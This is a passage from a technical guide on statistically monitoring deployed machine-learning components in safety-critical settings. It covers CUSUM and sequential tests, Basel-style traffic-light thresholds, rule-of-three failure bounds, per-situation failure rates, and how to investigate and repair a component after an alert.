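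Their replacement adds up (pⱼ − p₀ⱼ)² / p₀ⱼ across the categories and sets its colour limits from the sample size, the number of categories and a tolerated shift in each category. They choose the limits so that a population that has shifted by exactly the tolerated amount turns red at most 5% of the time, while one that has shifted by twice as much turns amber or red about 90% of the time. With 50 cases in five equal categories, amber corresponds to a shift of about two cases per category and red to about four.

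This makes the error rates explicit, but the recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases in 20 categories, it is only 0.15 percentage points per category. One real bank portfolio of that size was rated red with a PSI of 0.0045. A team monitoring a sign classifier would do better to test how large a shift starts to reduce accuracy and set the tolerance at that level.

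### What a small labelled sample adds

Comparing even a few hundred random outputs with ground truth shows whether the component is wrong more often, which distances do not show. If a person needs a minute to label a stored sign image, 250 images take about four hours.

An error rate estimated from 250 labelled signs is imprecise. A classifier that misreads 1% of signs will misread 2.5 of the 250 on average, and one that misreads 2% will misread five. But the better classifier can easily make five errors by chance, and the worse one only two. To get a more precise estimate, a team can label more cases, combine the results of several months, or get more information out of each label.

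### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have used control charts for about a century to detect when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. The basic version, the Shewhart chart, plots one figure per period and signals an alarm if that figure falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the normal average.

The hospital's software normally misses five of 100 bleeds a month. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so the upper limit is 11.5 and the chart raises an alarm at 12 misses. A false alarm occurs about once in 20 years. But if the software gets worse and misses eight bleeds a month on average, the chart has only a 10% chance of raising an alarm in any month, so the hospital waits about ten months on average for one. The chart tests each month's figure alone, even when the previous four were also high.

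A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. With xₜ misses in month t and an allowance k,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a good year does not hide a later decline. If k is 6 and the alarm limit is 10, monthly misses of 7, 9, 6, 8 and 10 give sums of 1, 4, 4, 6 and 10. The chart raises an alarm in the fifth month, although no month reached 12 misses. With these settings, false alarms are about as rare as on the Shewhart chart, but the average time to detect the decline to eight misses a month drops from ten months to between five and six.

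The allowance should lie between the normal rate and the rate that the team wants to catch. A lower alarm limit detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on models that predict the risk of 16 diseases. It introduced an artificial shift halfway through each of 48 runs and tested several limits, set as multiples of the normal standard deviation.

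| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay, in periods | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 3 |

Doubling the limit removed four fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections, which seems a good trade-off. The delays are measured only for shifts that the chart detected, and even the most sensitive setting missed seven. The false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, so a team would do well to check the chart on its own data before relying on an average.

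Cumulative sums can follow other quantities. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied one to a statistical distance between batches of COVID-19 audio recordings. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) applies one to calibration, meaning whether an image classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The chart's limits adapt as it runs to control the false-alarm rate at each step. After an alarm, a team can recalibrate the classifier's confidence scores on recent data, but it should also check whether the weather, season or time of day differs from those in the training set.

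According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a moving average that gives recent periods more weight is about as effective as a CUSUM and more convenient, because a CUSUM has to restart after every alarm.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate if the team runs it once. If the team runs it on new data every month, a sound component has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. For control charts, the false-alarm rate is instead given as the average time between false alarms, so a false alarm will come eventually.

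Sequential tests can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if somebody checks after every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such a test for deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). Their method, supervised risk monitoring, ignores shifts that do no harm. It works as follows:

1. Before release, the team measures the error rate on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound U₀ for the true rate.
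2. It decides how much worse the component may become, for instance by one percentage point, and calls this tolerance ε.
3. In service, it labels some cases as they arrive and calculates a lower bound Lₜ for the average error rate since release. The mathematics makes the bound wide enough to hold at all times together with a chosen probability, such as 80%.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as Lₜ exceeds U₀ + ε.

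If the bound calculated before release has at most a 5% chance of failing and the bound calculated in service has at most a 20% chance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25%. This holds without assuming anything about how conditions change.

Comparing bounds instead of measured error rates makes the alarm less sensitive, especially when errors are rare. A standard formula for the upper bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases and a δ of 5%, that adds 1.2 percentage points. A classifier that misread 1% of signs before release therefore gets an upper bound of 2.2%, and with a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm is triggered only when the lower bound in operation passes 3.2%. Tighter formulas can reduce this loss of sensitivity but not eliminate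 it.

The average since release also changes slowly. If the classifier runs for a year at a 1% error rate and then jumps to 4%, the average takes six more months to reach 2%, even if the team labels every case. The method is suited to detecting lasting decline early in a component's life. Later, a team could restart the test at fixed dates, though each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

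### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Labels are the expensive part, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label many cases and use a few true labels to correct its mistakes. For each period, the estimate is

error rate = η · A + (B − η · C)

A is the error rate on the unlabelled cases when the second model's answers are treated as correct. B is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on those cases when the second model's answers are treated as correct. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

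Suppose that η is 1 and that a larger classifier disagrees with the car's classifier on 3% of 1,500 unlabelled signs. On 100 labelled signs, the two disagree on 4%, but the car's classifier is wrong on 6%. The larger classifier evidently misses some errors, so the method adds the difference of two percentage points to the 3% and estimates an error rate of 5%. If the larger classifier is usually right, this correction varies less from sample to sample than the raw error rate on 100 signs, which makes the bounds tighter.

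The estimate is right on average, and the false-alarm guarantee from supervised risk monitoring holds, however bad the second model is. A poor second model only makes the method slower. The software adjusts η from past data so that it relies less on labels that have proved uninformative. All this requires the labelled cases to come from the same conditions as the unlabelled ones. If people label only the clear images, the correction is wrong for the foggy ones.

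Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first test, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. In the second, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Test | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with machine-made labels added | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
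| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. The new method cut the delay by 20% in one test and 12% in the other, a useful but modest gain given that it processed 16 times as many cases. A better second model shortened the delay in the language test, where the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have lengthened every delay.

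### The Basel traffic-light test

Control charts and sequential tests produce a single alarm, but bank regulators have used a statistical test with three colour-coded results since the 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so it needed a way to catch models that underestimated risk.

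Each day, the model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the bank counts the days on which its loss exceeded the estimate over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A sound model should have two or three such days. The bank's capital requirement is a risk figure multiplied by a factor that starts at three and rises with the count.

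| Exceedances in 250 days | Colour | Added to the factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 |
| 5 | Amber | 0.40 |
| 6 | Amber | 0.50 |
| 7 | Amber | 0.65 |
| 8 | Amber | 0.75 |
| 9 | Amber | 0.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 |

The limits are calculated from the binomial distribution. Amber starts at the lowest count for which a sound model would have that many exceedances or fewer at least 95% of the time, and red starts where that probability reaches at least 99.99%. The Basel Committee rejected a single limit because none would pass most sound models and also flag most bad ones.

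The penalty is sized to restore the model's intended coverage. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the model's figure covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, raising the figure by about 14% restores the 99%, and 14% of the multiplier of three gives a penalty of roughly 0.40. At amber, the penalty applies unless the bank can show that the model is sound. At red, the increase is automatic, and the bank has to start improving the model immediately.

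The version in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, effective from 2023, keeps the same counts. The factor now runs from 1.50 at green to 2.00 at red, still an increase of one third. A day for which the bank cannot calculate its loss or its risk figure counts as an exceedance, so a bank cannot lower its count by omitting data.

The same rules grade trading desks on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the profits calculated by a desk's risk model and those from a full revaluation. Over 250 days, green ends at a distance of 0.09 and red starts above 0.12. A desk that turns red loses the right to use its model until it returns to green, not just amber.

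### The test applied to 250 audited outputs

The same arithmetic applies directly to an ML component. For example, a team might have people check 250 randomly chosen outputs and tolerate a miss rate of 1%. Up to four misses would be green, five to nine amber, and ten or more red. The following probabilities come from the Basel Committee's 1996 tables.

| True miss rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
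| 1% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound component leaves green about 11% of the time. If its miss rate doubles, it stays green 44% of the time and reaches red only 3% of the time. Red is almost proof of a problem, but the absence of red is weak evidence that the component is sound. The miss rate has to quadruple before red becomes more likely than not. Nearly all useful warnings are amber, so a team that responds to amber only by continuing to watch will overlook most doublings.

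Regulators had reason to make red so strict, because a false red costs a bank a lot of money. In a hospital, an unnecessary investigation may take a few days of work, while an undetected decline harms patients. If red started at eight misses, a sound component would trigger it in only 0.4% of samples, and a component whose miss rate had doubled would trigger it in 13% of samples instead of 3%.

More labels help further. With 1,000 audited outputs, the Basel rules start amber at 15 misses and red at 24. A component with a doubled miss rate then stays green only about 10% of the time and reaches red about 21% of the time, so the result is still usually amber even with four times as many labels.

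The table describes a single test, but over five separate yearly samples, a sound component has a 44% chance of leaving green at least once. Banks repeat the count every quarter over the preceding 12 months, so successive samples overlap and one bad week can affect four results.

### What breaks the transfer

**Dependent cases.** The binomial calculation assumes that cases are independent. Suppose that the 250 images show only 50 signs, with five images of each, and that the classifier gets all five right or all five wrong. A single misread sign then produces five misses and an amber alert. With a true miss rate of 1%, a sound component triggers an amber or red alert 39% of the time instead of 11%, and a red alert 9% of the time instead of 0.03%. The Basel Committee recognised the same problem in financial markets, where one upheaval can cause ten exceedances in a few weeks, and it allowed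 supervisors to respond differently in such cases. An audit team can avoid much of this problem by taking one image per sign and spreading the sample over many drives.

**Late and biased labels.** A bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed enters the count only when the patient returns, so the most recent month always looks better than it was. Supervised risk monitoring can process labels that arrive late in batches, but its alarm will also be late. Bias is worse because waiting doesn't correct it. If auditors can see the software's answer and wrongly accept 30% of its misses, a true miss rate of 2% looks like 1.4%. The component then stays green 73% of the time instead of 44%. Auditors should therefore give their own answer before seeing the software's.

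**Rare harms.** If the tolerated rate is one miss in 10,000, a sample of 250 cases from a component that meets this rate will contain no misses 98% of the time. If the component misses ten times as often, the sample will still contain no misses 78% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 labelled cases without a single miss. For such harms, the team has to count something more frequent, such as near misses. An overall rate can also hide failures in a rare but dangerous situation, so the safety case needs failure rates for each situation as well.

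Testing many metrics at once produces more false alarms. A manufacturer that applies the 250-case test to ten components that are all working properly has a 68% chance of seeing at least one leave green. With 40 metrics that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a round of tests produces two false alarms on average. The usual correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which makes each test less likely to detect a real decline. It seems better to set formal limits only for the safety performance indicators, and to use the other metrics as clues when an indicator crosses its limit.

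### What organisations do in practice

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on monitoring in production, including research papers, interviews, surveys and the websites of 39 monitoring tools. Because many of the sources are vendors' descriptions of their own products, its counts reflect what people write about and sell, which may differ from what organisations run.

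Fixed thresholds, automatic alerts and dashboards are the most common monitoring methods in the sources. Shifts in inputs and in predictions are among the changes monitored most often, but only two sources describe monitoring for changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, such as a redesigned road sign would cause. Only one source examines components that run on a device such as a car, and the rest deal mostly with servers.

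Missing ground truth is a problem in 15 of the sources. Labels may arrive late or never, and acting on a prediction can prevent the label from being observed. If a car slows down because its classifier reported a sign, for example, nobody learns what the driver would have done. Eight sources offer substitutes, such as user behaviour, but it is unclear how far these can be trusted. Badly set thresholds, which can cause alarm fatigue, are also a problem in 15 sources, some of them the same ones. Software usually runs the checks and sends the alerts, but people still do much of the work of choosing thresholds and investigating causes.

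Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation. The review's list of detection techniques includes significance tests and statistical distances but has no category for cumulative sums or for tests that allow constant checking. A hospital that already counts its missed bleeds needs only one addition and one subtraction a month to keep a cumulative sum, so effort is unlikely to be why the method is missing.

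## Estimating failure rates for each operating situation

Control charts and sequential tests can show that a component has become worse, but not that it is safe enough, because a component's failure rate can be steady but too high. A safety case also needs an absolute figure for the failure rate, such as at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Field data can support such a figure if there is enough of it.

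### The rule of three

Suppose a component handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on a failure probability at about 3/n after n failure-free trials, also applies to operating time. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is exp(−λt), so the 95% upper bound on λ after t failure-free hours is about 3/t. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails at most once in a million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same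 figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need 300 days to collect three million hours.

Each failure means more evidence is needed to support the claim. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) says that the count has to restart after any failure. This is true if engineers repair the software, because the repaired version is different software, but they can keep counting if they leave it unchanged.

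In 2016 the American research organisation RAND made this calculation for driverless cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a driver. Distance alone isn't enough to show this, because the miles must also be free of deaths and the software and driving conditions must have stayed the same. Showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about five billion miles, according to a RAND figure cited in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

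Ladkin and Littlewood insist on three conditions: a constant failure rate, future inputs that follow the same distribution as past ones, and detection of every failure. They describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation, but which soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. Operating the software with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours it ran.

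Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software reliability. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February, which could run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. They prefer evidence of correctness gathered before release, which is reasonable for a program with a complete specification. A sign classifier has none, so its developers can hardly avoid counting failures. But the example shows that hours of operation are evidence only for the conditions in which the component ran.

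### What one overall rate hides

For example, a detector might succeed in 990 of 1,000 cases in clear weather and 12 of 20 in heavy rain. The pooled success rate is 1,002 out of 1,020, or 98.2%, which hides the 60% success rate in heavy rain. Heavy rain accounts for 2% of the cases but 44% of the failures.

A record with no failures can mislead in the same way. If the detector had succeeded in all 1,020 cases, the rule of three would put its overall failure rate below 0.3%. But the 20 successes in heavy rain would only put the failure rate for that situation below about 14%. This figure comes from the exact formula, which gives a slightly lower bound for such a small sample than the rule's approximation of 3/20. The same problem arises in drug safety with small groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies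 to subgroups too.

Real fleets also show large differences between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the results by city: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so it is weak evidence either way about whether the cars crash less often than human drivers there, and the pooled 68% doesn't change that.

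### How CUBICS counts

The method in *CUBICS*, which researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) published in August 2026, keeps a separate record for each situation. It has five steps:

1. Engineers choose the conditions that affect the component, such as rain, wind and time of day, and divide each into a few values. Every combination is a situation. Three conditions with two values each split the ODD into eight situations.
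2. For each situation, the software counts successes r and failures s.
3. It converts the counts into an "opinion" in Subjective Logic, a form of probability theory that represents missing evidence explicitly. The opinion has three parts that add up to 1:

   belief = r / (r + s + 2)

   disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

   uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate for each situation is belief + a · uncertainty, where a is the rate assumed before any evidence. This is usually 0.5, which is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the situation is uncertain, the software divides each new case among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. It then weights the result for each situation by how often that situation occurs, which gives an overall success rate and uncertainty.

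For the weather example, the formulas give:

| Record | Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 990 | 10 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 98.9% |
| Heavy rain | 12 | 8 | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.091 | 59.1% |
| Pooled | 1,002 | 18 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 98.1% |

With heavy rain in 2% of cases, the weighted success rate is 0.98 × 98.9% + 0.02 × 59.1% = 98.1%, the same as the pooled rate. Separate rates are useful when conditions change. If the detector moves to a region where it rains heavily 20% of the time, the team can keep all its counts and change only the weights, to 80% and 20%, which gives a success rate of 90.9%.

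The uncertainty figure is easy to misread because it depends only on the number of cases, not on how much the failure rate could plausibly vary. In heavy rain, the uncertainty is only 0.091, but the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 38% and 78%. Engineers can calculate such ranges from the probability distribution that corresponds to the opinion. For a record without failures, the 95% bound from this distribution is almost the same as the one given by the rule of three.

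Step 4 makes the situations look more alike than they are, because it doesn't use the failure as evidence of which situation the car was in. Suppose the car's sensors give a 70% probability of heavy rain and a 30% probability of clear weather when the detector misses a pedestrian. CUBICS adds 0.7 failures to the rain record and 0.3 to the clear record. But misses are far more common in rain, so Bayes' theorem, with the success rates in the table, would assign about 99% of the failure to rain.

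### The test on driving images

The researchers first simulated 5,000 cases in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

For a more realistic test, they trained YOLOv12-Large, an object-detection network, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one success if the network found the person, or one failure if it did not.

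| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

These rates count a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car, so they are not rates of dangerous failure. The differences between situations are still informative. Only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the network's poor performance there barely affects the pooled rate.

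Weighting the situations by frequency again gave an overall success rate of 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times the pooled figure. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high. Pooling treats all 24,650 people as evidence about one fixed rate, while CUBICS also accounts for the limited evidence in rare situations and the uncertainty about how often they occur.

The test does not show that CUBICS predicts failures better, because the researchers calculated the rates and compared the two methods on the same images. Checking the predictions on new drives would have been a stronger test. The 22 people in fog may also come from only a few images, in which case they provide less evidence than 22 independent cases would.

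The prior rate a made little difference where data were plentiful. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the result for clear days only from 64.99% to 65.03%, but moved the result for foggy dawn or dusk, where there was less data, from 21.7% to 28.3%. In the most extreme case, a truck appeared only once on a foggy night, and the network missed it. CUBICS gives an expected success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than concluding from one truck that the network never finds trucks in fog.

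Misjudging the operating situation is a bigger problem. The researchers moved up to half of the clear-day cases into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The failure-rate estimates for both situations became too optimistic, especially for the situation with few cases of its own. The researchers conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence.

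A small labeling error can make the estimate for a rare situation wrong while making it look better supported. Under the formulas, if the software mislabels just 1% of clear-day cases as foggy dawn, the expected success rate for foggy dawn rises from 25% to 51%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. People should therefore check the weather label on every case in a rare situation, which is practical because there are so few.

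### A colour for each situation, and a mark for too little evidence

A traffic-light scheme can assign each situation its own colour, so the same detector might be green in clear weather and red in heavy rain. It also needs a separate mark, here called grey, for situations with too little evidence to judge the detector's performance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a miss rate below 5% is acceptable and one above 20% is intolerable. For each situation, the team calculates a lower and an upper 95% bound on the miss rate. The situation is green if the upper bound is below 5% and red if the lower bound is above 20%. It is amber if the lower bound is between 5% and 20%. Otherwise, the situation is grey, because the data are not enough to determine whether the detector meets the 5% limit.

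| Situation | Successes | Bounds on the miss rate | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 990 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | Green |
| Night | 450 of 500 | 8% to 12% | Amber |
| Heavy rain | 12 of 20 | 22% to 61% | Red |
| Snow | 20 of 20 | 0% to 14% | Grey |

The detector has succeeded in every snow case, but there are too few cases to rate snow green. Heavy rain has equally few, but they are enough to rate it red, because it takes much less data to show that a detector is bad than to show that it is good. The same applies to the foggy dawns in the driving images. The researchers suggest restricting use or collecting more data for foggy dawns, but if the 22 cases are independent, the true success rate is very unlikely to be above 45%, so more data would make the estimate more precise without making the detector acceptable.

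In a grey situation, the car should respond at least as cautiously as at amber, or as at red if a failure could kill someone. Meanwhile, the detector can run in shadow mode to collect cases. Snow would be rated green after 59 cases without a miss. If one case in 1,000 involves snow, collecting 59 would take about 59,000 cases of ordinary driving, so it is quicker to send test cars where it snows.

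Dividing a claim by operating situation takes much more data when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million hours overall, 2% of driving is in heavy rain, and the team allots half of the allowed failures to heavy rain. The limit there is then 25 failures per million hours, which takes 120,000 failure-free hours of heavy rain to show. Collecting those hours through ordinary driving would take six million hours in total, twice as many as the pooled claim requires.

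The number of situations also grows quickly. Six conditions with four values each produce 4,096 situations, most of which would stay grey for years. Engineers can merge situations that should be equivalent for the component, such as calm and windy days for a camera behind a windscreen. Each merge brings back some of the pooling problem, so engineers should have a reason for it other than a shortage of data.

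### When the counts stop being valid

**Changing failure rates.** CUBICS assumes a stable failure rate within each situation and gives old and new cases the same weight. Its estimates therefore react slowly to a recent decline in performance, as does the average since release in supervised risk monitoring. To detect such declines, a team should run the tests for change over time on each situation's record. It can also discount old cases, for example by reducing all counts by 10% every month. But with 1,000 new cases a month, the discounted total never exceeds about 10,000, so even a record with no failures cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

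A situation can also be too broad. "Night" includes pedestrians in pale and dark coats, and the detector may mostly miss those in dark coats. If more people wear dark coats in winter, the failure rate at night rises.

The weighted total covers only the situations that engineers have defined. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by counting all use outside the intended conditions as failure. In its example, a stop-sign detector may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. If 0.05% of its use is outside the intended conditions, testing has to show a miss rate of at most 0.15%. A monitor that provably catches 30% of the misses raises this limit to 0.21%. The team has to estimate the 0.05% partly from expert judgement, because it can't take a representative sample of conditions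 that nobody has thought of.

**Model updates.** The counts apply to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version, and some road testing of each new version. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that each update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If the fleet of 1,000 cars gets a new model every 30 days, no version runs for more than 300,000 hours. Even with no failures, 300,000 hours supports a bound of only one failure per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target rate.

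When the model changes, the team can reuse some of its earlier work. The weights for the operating situations carry over, because the frequency of heavy rain, for example, does not depend on the model. For a perception component, the team can also run the new version on stored, labelled images and count the failures again, as long as the developers have not trained on those images. Bayesian methods can use confidence from earlier versions as a starting point, which may reduce the testing to a feasible amount, but the team then has to justify that confidence.

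Failures can go unnoticed in shadow mode, where software often compares the new component with the one in use. If both read a 30 km/h sign as 50, the log records a success. If the comparison reveals only half of the failures, three million hours without a recorded failure support a bound of two failures per million hours instead of one. If nobody knows what share it reveals, the log can't be used to set a bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a medical trial reports none.

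Faulty labels have the same effect. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues allow fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images, at 99.99% confidence. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label might hide a miss, the limit drops to 64.

People can estimate the number of hidden failures by labelling a random sample of the logged successes in each situation. The rule of three applies here too, so if they find none in a sample of 300, up to 1% of the logged successes could still be failures. Shadow-mode logs can therefore support a claim of one failure in a million only for failures that cannot go unnoticed, such as collisions, but a component in shadow mode does not control the car and so cannot cause a collision.

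## Investigating, repairing and returning a component to service

After a confirmed amber or red alert, people have to limit the harm, find the cause, repair the component and decide when to trust it again. Suppose a labelled sample confirms that a hospital's brain-bleed software now misses 12% of bleeds instead of 5%. The hospital does not yet know whether the problem is in the software, the scanner, the patients or the labels.

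### Limiting the harm first

Containment should start before anyone knows the cause of the problem. The hospital can have radiologists read unflagged scans within 15 minutes instead of an hour, or switch the software off. These measures can be crude because they only have to last until someone finds the cause.

An operator can contain a problem within a day, before a final repair is ready. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It used weather-related controls and map changes, which did not require a new model. When Waymo filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still working on the final repair.

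Before changing anything, the team should save the inputs, outputs, software versions and settings from the time of the failure. Otherwise, an automatic update can erase this evidence.

### Finding the cause

The table lists the usual suspects, starting with the two that are cheapest to check.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels | The extra errors disappear when two people relabel the sample independently | Correct the labels and leave the component alone |
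| Fault in the monitor | Alerts have risen, but the labelled error rate has not | Repair the monitor |
| Sensor or software change | Errors start on the date of an update, or on one scanner | Undo the change or adapt the component to it |
| New population | Errors concentrate in patients or places that the tests hardly covered | Narrow the ODD, then retrain |
| Changed practice | Familiar inputs now have different correct answers, or staff use the output differently | Retrain, or revise the requirement |

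Dates alone may not settle the question, because several things often change at once. Suppose the hospital updated both its scanners and the bleed software in the same week. The vendor can replay stored scans through both versions of the software. With 400 bleeds from each period, pooled from several hospitals that made the same two changes, the invented results might be:

| Software | Bleeds missed on scans from before the scanner update | Bleeds missed on scans from after it |
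|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 11% |
| New version | 5% | 12% |

The old software does almost as badly as the new software on recent scans, so undoing the software update would hardly help. The scanner update is the most likely cause, but the two sets of scans show different patients, so the vendor still has to check that the recent bleeds aren't simply smaller or fainter. The vendor can make these comparisons only if somebody has kept the old software and the original scans.

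### Choosing a remedy

Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest remedy, and it works even when nobody understands the fault. It reduces availability, however, and can become permanent if the repair is difficult. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall of 4,488 vehicles has no final repair yet.

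Recalibration changes how the software converts its scores into probabilities or decisions, but leaves the model alone. It suits cases where bleeds look the same as before and have only become rarer or more common. If the model is otherwise sound, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of a bleed now / odds of a bleed in the training data)

Suppose 10% of the training scans showed a bleed, but only 2% do in an outpatient clinic. If the software gives a scan a 20% probability of showing a bleed, the odds are 0.25. Correcting for the clinic's lower rate reduces the odds to 0.046, a probability of about 4%. Recalibration doesn't change how the scans rank by probability, so it can't help software that no longer distinguishes bleeds from healthy tissue.

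Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version. This is attractive when the decline started with an update, because the old version has a track record in service. But it removes every improvement made since, possibly including safety fixes, and the old version may no longer work with the current sensors or maps.

Retraining is the remedy for inputs the model has never learned to handle, but it is slower and riskier than the other remedies. Withdrawal is right when no repair can meet the requirement, or when the component's benefits no longer justify the risk.

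### What retraining can break

A neural network uses the same internal numbers for every input. Training it on signs in fog changes numbers it also uses for signs in sunshine, so it can lose abilities the training was not meant to change.

Suppose the old classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 stored signs and the retrained one misreads 80. The retrained classifier might have corrected 70 of the old errors and made 50 new ones. If the two classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would still occur about 8% of the time, so the overall improvement is doubtful. The new errors may also cluster. If 40 of them are among the 200 signs photographed in heavy rain, and none of the 70 corrections are, the error rate in heavy rain rises by 20 percentage points while the overall rate falls.

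Engineers therefore need to retest much more than the fault they set out to repair:

- They test every operating situation separately, on labelled images that the developers have not used for training.
- They replay past failures, including those that earlier versions had already put right.
- They rebuild any monitor that depends on the model. The boxes around internal values and the thresholds for conformal prediction belong to the old network and may be meaningless for the new one.
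- They repeat the tests on the version that will run on the real hardware.
- They test the whole system, because other software may rely on habits of the old component.

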